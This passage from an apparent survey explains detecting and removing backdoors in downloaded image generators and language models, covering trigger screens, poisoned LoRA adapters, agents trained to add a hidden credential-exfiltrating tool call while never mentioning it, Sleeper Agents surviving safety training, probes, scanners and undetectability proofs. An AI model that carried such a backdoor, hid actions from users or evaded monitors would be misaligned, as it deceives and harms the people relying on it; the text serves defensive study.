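Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UFID*, present a screen that also works on prompts. It needs only black-box access, so even a customer of somebody else's service could use it. The idea is that a small change to a clean input should noticeably change the picture, whereas a trigger should keep producing the target. For each request, the software does the following:

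1. It makes several variants of the input. If the input is noise, it adds a little more noise. If the input is a prompt, it appends an unrelated phrase, such as "Iron Man".
2. It generates a picture from the original input and from each variant.
3. It uses a second network to measure how similar each pair of pictures is.
4. It rejects the request if the pictures are too similar overall. The user needs a small set of examples to decide how similar is too similar.

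UFID detected 89% to 95% of inputs with triggers on models that generate pictures from noise alone. Its precision, the share of rejected inputs that contained a trigger, was 90% to 97%. It did less well on text-to-image models, where it detected 72% to 95% of inputs with triggers, with a precision of 73% to 92%.

The paper's main results don't include a false-alarm rate, but a rough one follows from these figures if the tests used equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs:

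false-alarm rate = share of triggers caught × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives 3% to 10% for noise and 8% to 28% for prompts. A user could lower the rate by requiring greater similarity before rejecting a request, but would then miss more triggers.

For a CIFAR-10 model, the screen increased the average time per picture from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds. Guan and colleagues report only a slight increase for a text-to-image model with a faster denoising method. Computation can increase more than waiting time, because a graphics processor can generate several pictures at once. Four variants gave the best balance of speed and accuracy in one of their tests, and with that setting the model makes five pictures to deliver one.

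UFID relies on the target pictures resembling each other, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when those pictures are as varied as clean ones. It would probably miss the dark-skinned doctors in Naseh and colleagues' experiment, because those pictures still followed the rest of the prompt. Guan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about UFID. Detection became less reliable in that test, but the backdoor soon stopped producing its target.

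### Watching the network while it runs

A user who runs the model can also look for signs of a backdoor in its internal computations. A text-to-image model computes an attention map for each word in a prompt, which shows how strongly that word influences each part of the picture. The map for "dog" should be strongest where the dog is. A trigger tends to make the other words' maps resemble its own. *T2IShield* uses the maps to flag suspicious prompts, then looks for the word responsible and discards false positives.

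T2IShield caught 95% of triggers from one backdoor method with 80% precision, and 85% from another with 96% precision, according to results that Guan and colleagues quote from the T2IShield paper. The same rough calculation gives false-alarm rates of about 24% and 4%. So T2IShield did not clearly outperform UFID, even with access to the network's internals. It should need less computing, though, because the network produces the maps anyway and the first stage needs no extra pictures.

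NaviDet, a 2025 method, monitors neuron activity instead, because a trigger word tends to change it sharply in the first denoising steps. Lin and colleagues also saw the strongest response in their backdoored model during those steps.

These signs come from studying existing backdoors, and later backdoors may not show them. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two earlier signs, including the low output variety that UFID uses, fail to reveal more recent attacks. The paper proposes tracking how the attention maps change from one denoising step to the next, instead of examining static maps. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) found that existing screens did much worse against less conspicuous triggers. Its own detector changes the strength of the attention and observes how the model responds.

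*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) describes a detector that learns how clean pictures normally develop out of noise and flags prompts whose pictures develop differently. To find the trigger, it replaces words in the prompt with others that carry little meaning. *Backdoor Sentinel* similarly compares each picture's development with a normal range. This approach seems more likely to work on unfamiliar backdoors, since it doesn't look for one particular symptom. The 2026 paper reports success against diverse attacks, but researchers can only test a detector on backdoors they already have. These detectors might also flag unusual but harmless prompts, whose pictures could develop differently too.

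### Retraining and pruning without a known trigger

Some users may prefer to try to remove the backdoor once instead of screening every request. The simplest method is to continue training the model on clean data. In the experiments on image generators by An and colleagues described earlier, however, the trigger still worked almost every time after ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean data. More data and longer training might work better, but the user downloaded the model to avoid that much training.

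It is also unclear whether retraining harms a clean model, because the only figure Chou and colleagues give for this is the contradictory FID of 28.59 mentioned earlier.

Pruning removes the neurons that seem responsible for a backdoor. For classifiers, Wu and Wang (2021) developed adversarial neuron pruning, which first changes a network's weights in the way that most increases its errors. A backdoored classifier should then output the attacker's chosen label even without the trigger, which reveals the neurons to remove.

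Chou and colleagues tried the first half of this method on three backdoored diffusion models to see whether the disturbance would make them output their target pictures. They had to alter the procedure because the original failed on a diffusion model. In one case, the average squared pixel difference between the output and the target fell to 0.030 after three rounds, but by the fifth it had risen to 0.106 and the output was black. When they doubled the size of each adjustment, the difference started at 0.114 and grew with every round.

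Chou and colleagues knew the target, so they could see that the third round was the best. A user wouldn't know which round to trust, or whether a dark smudge was a hidden picture or a sign that the network had collapsed. The researchers judged the method unstable, but they were testing it as a detector, so the experiment doesn't establish how well pruning would work as a repair.

### Limiting pixel values during generation

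The most promising result in Chou and colleagues' 2022 paper was one they found by accident. Diffusion models usually store each pixel value as a number between −1 and 1. At every denoising step, the software can use the network's noise estimate to predict the finished picture:

predicted picture = (noisy image − √(1 − *a*) × estimated noise) / √*a*

This is the mixing formula from training, rearranged. Clipping replaces any predicted value above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1, and denoising continues from the corrected prediction. The user needs control of the generation software but doesn't have to change the weights or know anything about the trigger.

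In one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, clipping raised the average squared pixel difference between the triggered output and the target from about 0.00001 to 0.109. The model's FID barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90, and the clean model's improved slightly, from 14.83 to 14.31. Some trace of the target remained. The backdoored model's structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 1.00 to 0.28, while a clean model's output scored 0.03.

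Chou and colleagues suggested that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and moves the process back towards normal generation, but they left the details to future work. They also warned that the defence might not work against more advanced backdoors.

All of these tests used the same sampler, the part of the software that uses the network's noise estimates to produce the next, cleaner image. A user can switch samplers without changing the weights. Many newer samplers, unlike the original one, add no noise between steps.

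In 2023, Chou and colleagues tested clipping with nine configurations of newer samplers. The table compares two of these configurations with the original sampler, for backdoors with the same trigger and target. The last two columns give the average squared pixel difference between the generated image and the target when the input contains the trigger and clipping is on.

| Sampler | Clean model's FID without clipping | Clean model's FID with clipping | Distance from target, clean model | Distance from target, backdoored model |
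|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.83 | 14.31 | 0.176 | 0.168 |
| UniPC | 11.15 | 185.20 | 0.233 | 0.0055 |
| Heun's method | 12.14 | 177.35 | 0.234 | 0.0046 |

With clipping and the original sampler, the backdoored model's triggered output was hardly any closer to the target than a clean model's. With the other two samplers, the trigger still worked, and clipping ruined the clean model's pictures. Chou and colleagues concluded that clipping to this range is not an ideal defence for most newer samplers.

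The damage to the clean model can't have come from a backdoor, but it may partly reflect how the researchers applied the defence. In 2022 they clipped the predicted picture, but their 2023 paper describes clipping the intermediate images, which still contain noise. In pure noise, about 32% of the values lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping to that range would distort ordinary noise. If the software did clip the intermediate images, clipping only the predicted picture might do less harm with the newer samplers.

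It is also hard to tell why the backdoor survived. The figures for the original sampler come from the 2022 experiments, and the newer samplers ran models with a different kind of backdoor, so either the change of sampler or the change of backdoor could be the reason. The range of samplers may be narrower than it seems. For this trigger and target, six of the nine configurations have identical results to the last printed digit, which is surprising for different algorithms.

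Changing the sampler seemed to work as a defence in 2022, but the following year the same researchers made backdoors that worked with newer samplers. The output of one 2022 backdoored model was about 0.009 from the target with the original sampler and about 0.13 with three newer ones, close to the 0.148 of a clean model. The FID stayed good with the newer samplers, so a user who switched to save time would have disabled most of that backdoor without knowing it.

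A defence that works in one experiment has therefore been tested with only one network, one sampler and one kind of backdoor, and it may fail if any of them changes. A user can check part of this by repeating the utility check with the defence switched on and the sampler they plan to use. This would immediately reveal image quality as poor as an FID of 185, but it can't show whether the backdoor survived.

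### The cost if the model was clean all along

Suppose the design studio from the earlier example uses a clean text-to-image model for 10,000 requests a month. The table shows how many false alarms the studio would get at the rates above. The figures for the two prompt screens are rough because they depend on the assumption of equal test sets.

| Precaution | Access needed | Effect on 10,000 requests to a clean model |
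|---|---|---|
| Testing the noise (DisDet) | The starting noise | About 20 grids to redraw |
| Comparing outputs (UFID, four variants) | Inputs and outputs | About 800 to 2,800 prompts rejected and 40,000 extra pictures generated |
| Reading attention maps (T2IShield) | The network's internals | About 350 to 2,400 prompts rejected |
| Clipping with the original sampler | The generation software | No loss of quality in the CIFAR-10 test |
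| Clipping with a newer sampler | The generation software | Severe damage to every picture, if the CIFAR-10 result carries over |

Neither prompt screen is worth using for a studio whose own staff write all the prompts. If a trigger appeared in one prompt in 210,000, the rate estimated earlier for the words "Chinese" and "eating", a screen with a false-alarm rate of 8% would raise about 17,000 false alarms for each real trigger, assuming it could detect that kind of trigger at all.

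A public service has more reason to screen prompts despite the drawbacks, because an attacker can send it the trigger deliberately and repeatedly. The operator could let some flagged requests through after a person has checked the picture, or could log flagged prompts and look for a word that keeps recurring. One flagged prompt is very weak evidence of a backdoor, but 50 that share an odd word and produce the same unrelated picture would be good reason to withdraw the model.

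## Does the same scenario hold for language models?

Hub users can accept a backdoored language model, as they can a backdoored image generator, because their tests contain only clean inputs. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model much as Rawat and colleagues define a backdoored image generator, with one distribution of responses for prompts that contain the trigger and another for all other prompts. The two cases differ in how the user measures quality and in how much harm the target can do.

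### Benchmark scores as the utility check

The design studio could compute an FID because it had the face generator's training photographs. Someone who downloads a language model seldom has its training text. The usual substitute is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The acceptance rule becomes

average benchmark score ≥ advertised or expected score

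Benchmarks are a better check than FID in one way. Many language models on hubs are fine-tuned versions of other public models, so the user can run the same benchmark on the original and get a baseline that doesn't come from the publisher. But as with FID, the publisher can run the test before releasing the model, and the score can miss a backdoor because it is an average over clean inputs.

Searching for the trigger is harder in text than in images. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient, but a prompt is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. At that size, a five-token trigger would be one of more than 3 × 10²² possible sequences, far too many to try.

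### A backdoor in an add-on file

Many publishers share only an adapter, a small file of changes that the user applies to a public base model. The most common kind, called LoRA, stores each change as two narrow tables of numbers, *B* and *A*. Their product has the same shape as the table of weights it changes, *W*:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*

A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights, but an adapter of rank 16 can change it using two narrow tables that hold only 32,000 numbers in total. The rank is the width of the narrow tables. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that hubs host hundreds of thousands of these adapters and tests whether such small files can carry a backdoor.

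Lelle's attacker trains an adapter for a stated task, tests it, and publishes it with any description they choose. The attacker can't change the software that the user runs or the base model, whose files the user can verify with a hash. The user has the adapter and the base model and can try any prompt, but doesn't have the training data. This user is better placed than the studio because the adapter contains everything the attacker changed.

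The adapters turned a small language model into a security filter that labels incoming prompts as attacks or as harmless. The trigger was meant to make the filter label a prompt "harmless". An attacker could easily deliver a trigger to such a filter, because it reads prompts from strangers.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoors. On 116 test prompts, a clean adapter gave the right label 95.7% of the time, while two adapters with fully working backdoors scored 95.7% and 94.8%. Each of the three caught 54 or 55 of the 60 attacks in the test when the trigger was absent, but the two backdoored adapters labelled all 60 as harmless when it was present. With so few prompts, chance alone can move a score by almost four points, so the test could not have exposed a slight loss of quality.

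Lelle built two detectors. The first puts phrases in front of test prompts and checks whether the labels change. It separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger. A user wouldn't know which words to include, and without shared words the detector caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters, with no false alarms. With a second, quite different trigger, one of the detector's two measures failed entirely.

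The second detector measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread across the parts of the network, without running the model. Lelle reports its results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector had an AUC of 1 on the original base model but only 0.65 on a larger model from the same family. A threshold set for adapters of one rank missed every backdoored adapter of a lower rank and flagged every clean adapter of a higher rank. A user can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but would need a collection of known clean and backdoored adapters to set a new threshold.

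Both main results come from the same 34 adapters that Lelle used to set the thresholds, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. The first detector's thresholds also worked on the larger model and on one from another company, which is a harder test. The first detector is therefore more useful to a user than the second, even though its detection rate depends on luck in choosing phrases.

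### Agents with a hidden tool call

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or changing files. Each request to run something is a tool call. The target of a backdoor can therefore be an action, which does damage even if no one reads the agent's reply.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents of this kind. Their attacker trains and publishes the model but has no control over the user's prompts, computer or monitoring. The user chooses the model for its benchmark scores and may watch its tool calls, but doesn't examine the weights. When a certain condition holds, the agent does the work that the user asked for and also issues a second command, which would send the user's credentials to an outsider. (The destination did not exist, and the experiments touched no real system.)

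The backdoor's condition is an ordinary fact about the agent's circumstances that already appears in its instructions. Nobody has to deliver a trigger, so even a private user who writes every prompt is at risk. The objection that Aiken and colleagues raised against triggers in an image generator's starting noise therefore does not apply here.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared the backdoored agents with the original models and with clean models fine-tuned the same way but without the backdoor. They tested two model sizes, 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and made three backdoored versions of each.

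| Model | Correct tool call on ordinary requests | Hidden call when the condition holds | Hidden call on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion, backdoored | 88.0% to 88.7% | 99.6% to 99.7% | 0% to 0.3% |
| 8 billion, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
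| 8 billion, backdoored | 89.0% to 89.7% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 0.6% |

All six backdoored agents did their advertised job slightly better than the clean agent of the same size, so a user who picked the best performer would have picked a backdoored one. Most of Chou and colleagues' backdoored image generators similarly beat the original on FID.

General benchmarks didn't help either. Across 18 of them, the larger backdoored models averaged between 0.1 points below the original and 0.6 points above it. The smaller ones averaged about 6 points below, so a user who rejected any model scoring below the original would have rejected them. But Pallakonda and colleagues report that clean fine-tuned models scored much like the backdoored ones, so this rule would reject clean models too. Safety and truthfulness benchmarks also didn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. On one, the larger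 backdoored model came within 0.3 points of the clean one, and on another the backdoored models scored higher.

At the standard setting, the agents' replies gave users no evidence of the hidden call, because none of the six models ever mentioned it. The original models mentioned it in more than 90% of their replies when the researchers showed them the same call and its result.

The tool calls were more revealing. Five of the six agents issued the hidden call at least twice in 1,000 ordinary requests, even though the condition for it did not hold. A user who read every command from the first 1,000 requests would therefore have had a good chance of catching most of these agents, if the extra command looked out of place.

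A user can make such slips more frequent by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. At a very high temperature, the backdoored agents issued the hidden call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, while the clean ones never did in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. This test needs only the weights, so a user could run it before accepting a model. But the researchers found the hidden calls by searching for a command they already knew. They suggest that a general detector of dangerous commands could replace that search, but they did not test this on other commands.

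They did test such a detector as a monitor for agents in use. A small classifier screens every tool call before it runs, and a language model then reads the conversation around the most suspicious calls to check whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms, compared with about 164 if the classifier were used alone. The full monitor added about half a second per call on average.

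Every hidden call in the test was the same command in a different conversation. The perfect detection rate therefore shows that the monitor reliably detected one command, and Pallakonda and colleagues say that how well it detects a variety of commands is a separate question. Even so, the monitor has an advantage over many detectors for image generators, because it checks for dangerous actions and does not depend on a theory of how the backdoor works. It could also stop a dangerous command unrelated to a backdoor.

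Their last method compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model. In the smaller backdoored model, the largest shift in any part of the network was 2.2 times as big as in its clean counterpart. In the larger one, it was about 1.5 times as big. This method requires training a clean counterpart with the same recipe as the suspect, and the publisher may have described that recipe falsely. A hub might be able to do this, but an ordinary user could not.

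### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Much of this work refers to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models on examples of two behaviours that depended on a trigger. In one, the model was helpful until the trigger appeared, then repeated a fixed hostile sentence. In the other, the model wrote safe code until the trigger appeared, then code with security flaws.

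Hubinger and colleagues then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviours. They tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good responses), and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai explain in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger. The bad behaviour disappears on the test prompts while the real trigger still works.

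Further safety training therefore may not remove a backdoor from a downloaded language model, just as ordinary fine-tuning left An and colleagues' image backdoors in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later research in which a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. This suggests that backdoors in language models aren't necessarily permanent, though a user would still have no simple way to confirm that one had been removed.

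### Reading the model's internal activity

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported that a very simple tool could tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe reduces the list to one score:

score = *d* · *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *d* is a fixed direction that the researchers find by comparing the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUC above 0.99 for the probes. Some of the contrasting prompts were generic and contained no information about the trigger, so a user of such a probe would not have to guess the trigger.

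The probe still works only when a prompt contains the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such prompts. Like the detector in *Backdoor Sentinel*, it is therefore more useful for monitoring a model already in use.

The probe may also flag harmless text because it is unusual. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes trying the method on models that somebody else had backdoored. Harmless but unusual strings separated from normal prompts about as well as real triggers did. This is one informal attempt, but it suggests that the problem could arise in models built differently from Anthropic's.

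Detecting a trigger inside a network also may not reveal which part to repair. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with a harmless backdoor and broke their activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the backdoor behaviour, and switching them on rarely caused it. Features in another part of the network did control it, so a user would have to find those to disable the backdoor.

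### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and can run before anyone uses the model. It avoids the hopeless search through all possible triggers by exploiting a weakness of their test models, which had memorised the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scan has four steps:

1. The software gives the model an almost empty prompt and collects 510 outputs with different settings. Some of these outputs repeat pieces of the training examples, often including the trigger.
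2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and less like the normal answer. The network also processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

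The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In many of the test models, an incomplete or slightly altered trigger also activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*, using models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

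The scanner caught all 12 fixed-sentence models based on Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini, but only four of six based on a small version of Qwen. The team also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models and found lower detection rates than their inventors had claimed. Lin and colleagues reported a similar problem with Elijah's repairs in their benchmark.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner can't examine a model available only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss other types of trigger, such as those a developer adds to prove ownership of a model. The team had not tested it on models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

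The scanner's last step, deciding whether a candidate worked, depends on the kind of target. The team used one measure for fixed sentences and another for flaws in program code. A different kind of target, such as a hidden tool call, would probably need a new measure. The team's claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target therefore applies only to the search for candidates.

Memorisation may also be less common than the scanner requires. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples.

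Their alternative starts with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it on ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect, then give both models new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

difference for prompt *x* = Σ ‖*h*_reference(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

The reference was not trained on the trigger, so it should not respond to it as the suspect does. The difference between the two should be large for prompts with the trigger and, more usefully, for prompts on related subjects. A user could then read the highest-scoring prompts for an idea of what to investigate.

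Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each of eight backdoored models. They scored the top ten of each list on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The lists for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while random lists averaged about 0.01 to 0.02. The method can therefore help an investigator decide which prompts to examine first, but it can't show whether a model has a backdoor, because even a clean model has a top ten. The researchers say they couldn't have tailored the prompts to the backdoors, but they had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. A user who has no idea what the trigger is might not have such prompts in the collection.

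### Masked diffusion language models

Most language models generate one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills in several at a time, over a few steps. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for these models called UNMASK. Shengwei An and Sheng-Yen Chou, who are on the team, also worked on Elijah, a defence for image generators.

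Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has white-box access and perhaps a few clean examples, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the poisoned training data. That is a fair description of a technically able hub user. UNMASK gives each token in a prompt a score:

suspicion = influence × *m* / (*m* + *c*)

Influence is how much the predicted answer changes when the software blanks out the token. *c* is the probability the model assigns to the token when the rest of the prompt is visible, and *m* is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose *m* is 0.001. If the surrounding words make the token likely, with *c* at 0.2, the fraction is about 0.005 and the token doesn't look suspicious. If they make it less likely, with *c* at 0.0001, the fraction is about 0.91. A token therefore looks suspicious if it strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit its surroundings.

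The calculation uses the model's ability to fill a blank anywhere in the text, which ordinary language models do not directly offer. It needs only the first denoising step, so the software can stop a suspicious prompt before the model has written an answer.

Across 40 combinations of models and backdoors, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best older method adapted for comparison caught 54.8%. After finding the trigger, UNMASK retrains the model to imitate a frozen copy's answers to 512 clean prompts. This cut the trigger's average success rate from 95% to 1% and largely preserved the model's quality.

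The results are excellent, but UNMASK, like the probes, reacts only when a trigger appears in a prompt. The tests also covered only two published ways of making the backdoor. White-box access let the defender detect and repair backdoors far more effectively, but the defender still didn't know what to test before accepting the model.

### Test models and real attackers

Researchers made nearly all the models in these studies for backdoor research. This hardly affects the claim that benchmarks can miss a backdoor, since one working example proves it. It does affect the detection rates, which depend on which backdoors the researchers chose to build. Microsoft's team made 45 of its 47 backdoored models itself, and the two from Hugging Face had the same fixed-sentence target. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one hidden command and one condition in one family of models.

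Backdoors tend to be harder to detect as they become more realistic. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the target behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The nearest thing to a blind test is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. The firm put backdoors into three language models with 671 billion weights each, and into a small one for practice. Contestants could download the weights as well as send prompts. Unlike an ordinary user, they knew that each model had a backdoor. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* quotes the organisers as telling them that a trigger caused "dramatically different behavior". According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved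 the first large one. Nobody fully solved the other two.

False leads were a serious problem. tushard found that some harmless opening lines repeatedly made the first large model write insecure password code, while very similar lines did not. This behavior looked just like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. zxsimon had more success with the practice model, by exaggerating the differences between its weights and those of the public original until the target appeared. A candidate list inspired by Microsoft's method had found nothing on the same model. On the large models, zxsimon's team found strings that reliably produced strange output, and two control experiments seemed to confirm them, but the team's answer for the first model didn't match the one Jane Street later published.

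The contest involved only four models, and its designers wanted a hard puzzle, so it probably overstates how difficult it is to detect a typical malicious upload. A careless attacker's backdoor could be much easier to find. Pallakonda and colleagues got a working backdoor in 63 training runs, and 25 of those runs produced agents that issued the hidden call on more than 2% of ordinary requests. A user who read the commands from a few hundred requests to one of those agents would almost certainly have seen the hidden call. But an attacker can run the same test and publish one of the other 38 agents.

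## Could any test prove that a downloaded model has no backdoor?

A user can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding a trigger that works, but proving that it has none is much harder because the proof has to cover every possible input. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have shown that no practical test can prove this, even with access to all the weights. Most of their theorems are about classifiers, so they apply only indirectly to image generators.

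### Trying every input

Take a model that accepts tiny greyscale pictures, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, where each of the 784 pixels has one of 256 shades. The number of possible pictures is

256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸

Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would still be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, far too many for any computer to try. There are also too many possible text inputs to try, as the earlier count of five-token triggers showed.

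A user with black-box access can't rule out a backdoor, however cleverly they choose inputs, because some other model would give the same answers to every input they tried and a different answer to one they didn't. The results can support a statistical claim, such as the earlier one that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 outputs are odd, but they can't show what the model does on one input that an attacker picks.

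People can prove facts about a calculation without running it on every input. For example, anyone who reads a program that doubles whole numbers can see that its answer will always be even. A user with white-box access to a network might hope to prove in the same way that it never misbehaves.

### A definition of "undetectable"

Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable when the detectors they tried missed it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the word a precise meaning. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company can train it honestly, or it can use a second procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering a few small details. These alterations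 are the trigger, and they may differ from one application to the next.

Now suppose that somebody tosses a coin and gives a tester an honest classifier for heads and a backdoored one for tails. The tester runs a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its usefulness depends on

advantage = |P(alarm on an honest model) − P(alarm on a backdoored model)|

A test that flags 5% of clean models and 5% of backdoored ones has an advantage of zero. In general, if a fair coin flip decides which kind of model the tester gets, the tester can guess the kind correctly with a probability of at most ½ + advantage/2.

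A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a security setting *n*, which works rather like the length of an encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other fixed power of *n*. A tester with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor, just as someone with unlimited time could break most encryption by trying every key.

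### The theorems of 2022

The black-box theorem applies to every procedure that trains a classifier or a model that predicts a number. For each such procedure, there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't reverse in a reasonable time. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a common candidate. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

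Part of this result also matters to users who have the weights. Even a tester who can read the whole backdoored model can't efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original, so trigger inversion would fail. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the tester may still be able to work out from the weights that the model has a backdoor. The tester could then reject the model, but couldn't demonstrate what the backdoor does.

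The white-box theorems make a stronger claim about far fewer models. The tester now gets a complete description of the network, and still no efficient test can tell whether it has a backdoor. The proofs cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random:

- For networks that use "random Fourier features", the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a great many dimensions, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems.
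- For networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that computers can't efficiently find a "planted clique". This is a group of points, all connected to each other, that somebody has hidden in a large random web of connections.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they proved. Their white-box theorems don't apply to someone who has the weights of an ordinary deep classifier, or to anyone who downloads a diffusion model. They describe the white-box result more modestly as a proof of concept.

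The lattice-based backdoor also turned out to be weak. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model more strongly than the backdoor does, so the attacker's secret, though well hidden, gives them no special power.

According to another theorem from 2022, any neural network has an equivalent, about the same size and one layer deeper, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting weights in training, so fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. But a user who fine-tuned such a network would see that it hadn't changed, which would be a reason for suspicion.

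### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks trained in any way, provided that every publisher, honest or not, obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof needs one-way functions and a very strong kind of obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. The extension to language models also assumes a way of hiding a coded message in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning.

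Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one, so an attacker cannot rely on it if the victim expects ordinary, readable weights and would refuse anything else.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem removes the limit on the tester's computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that training never changes, and must turn a long list of numbers into a shorter one. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Honest and backdoored models are then so alike statistically that no test whatsoever can have an advantage of more than roughly

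√(*m*/*n*)

where *n* is now the number of values that enter the first layer and *m* the number that leave it. This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. With a million values in and 100 out, it gives 0.01. The team's demonstration used small pictures of clothes, with 784 values in and 256 out, which gives 0.57 and so guarantees very little. They left the exact figure for networks of that size to future work.

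This backdoor lets its owner change any input considerably while keeping the output almost the same, which might, for example, produce a false match in a system that compares pictures. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can do this efficiently.

Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody knows which inputs they are. In principle, an honest publisher and an attacker could therefore upload identical files. The only difference would be that the attacker knew a secret, and no examination of the file could reveal that.

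| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
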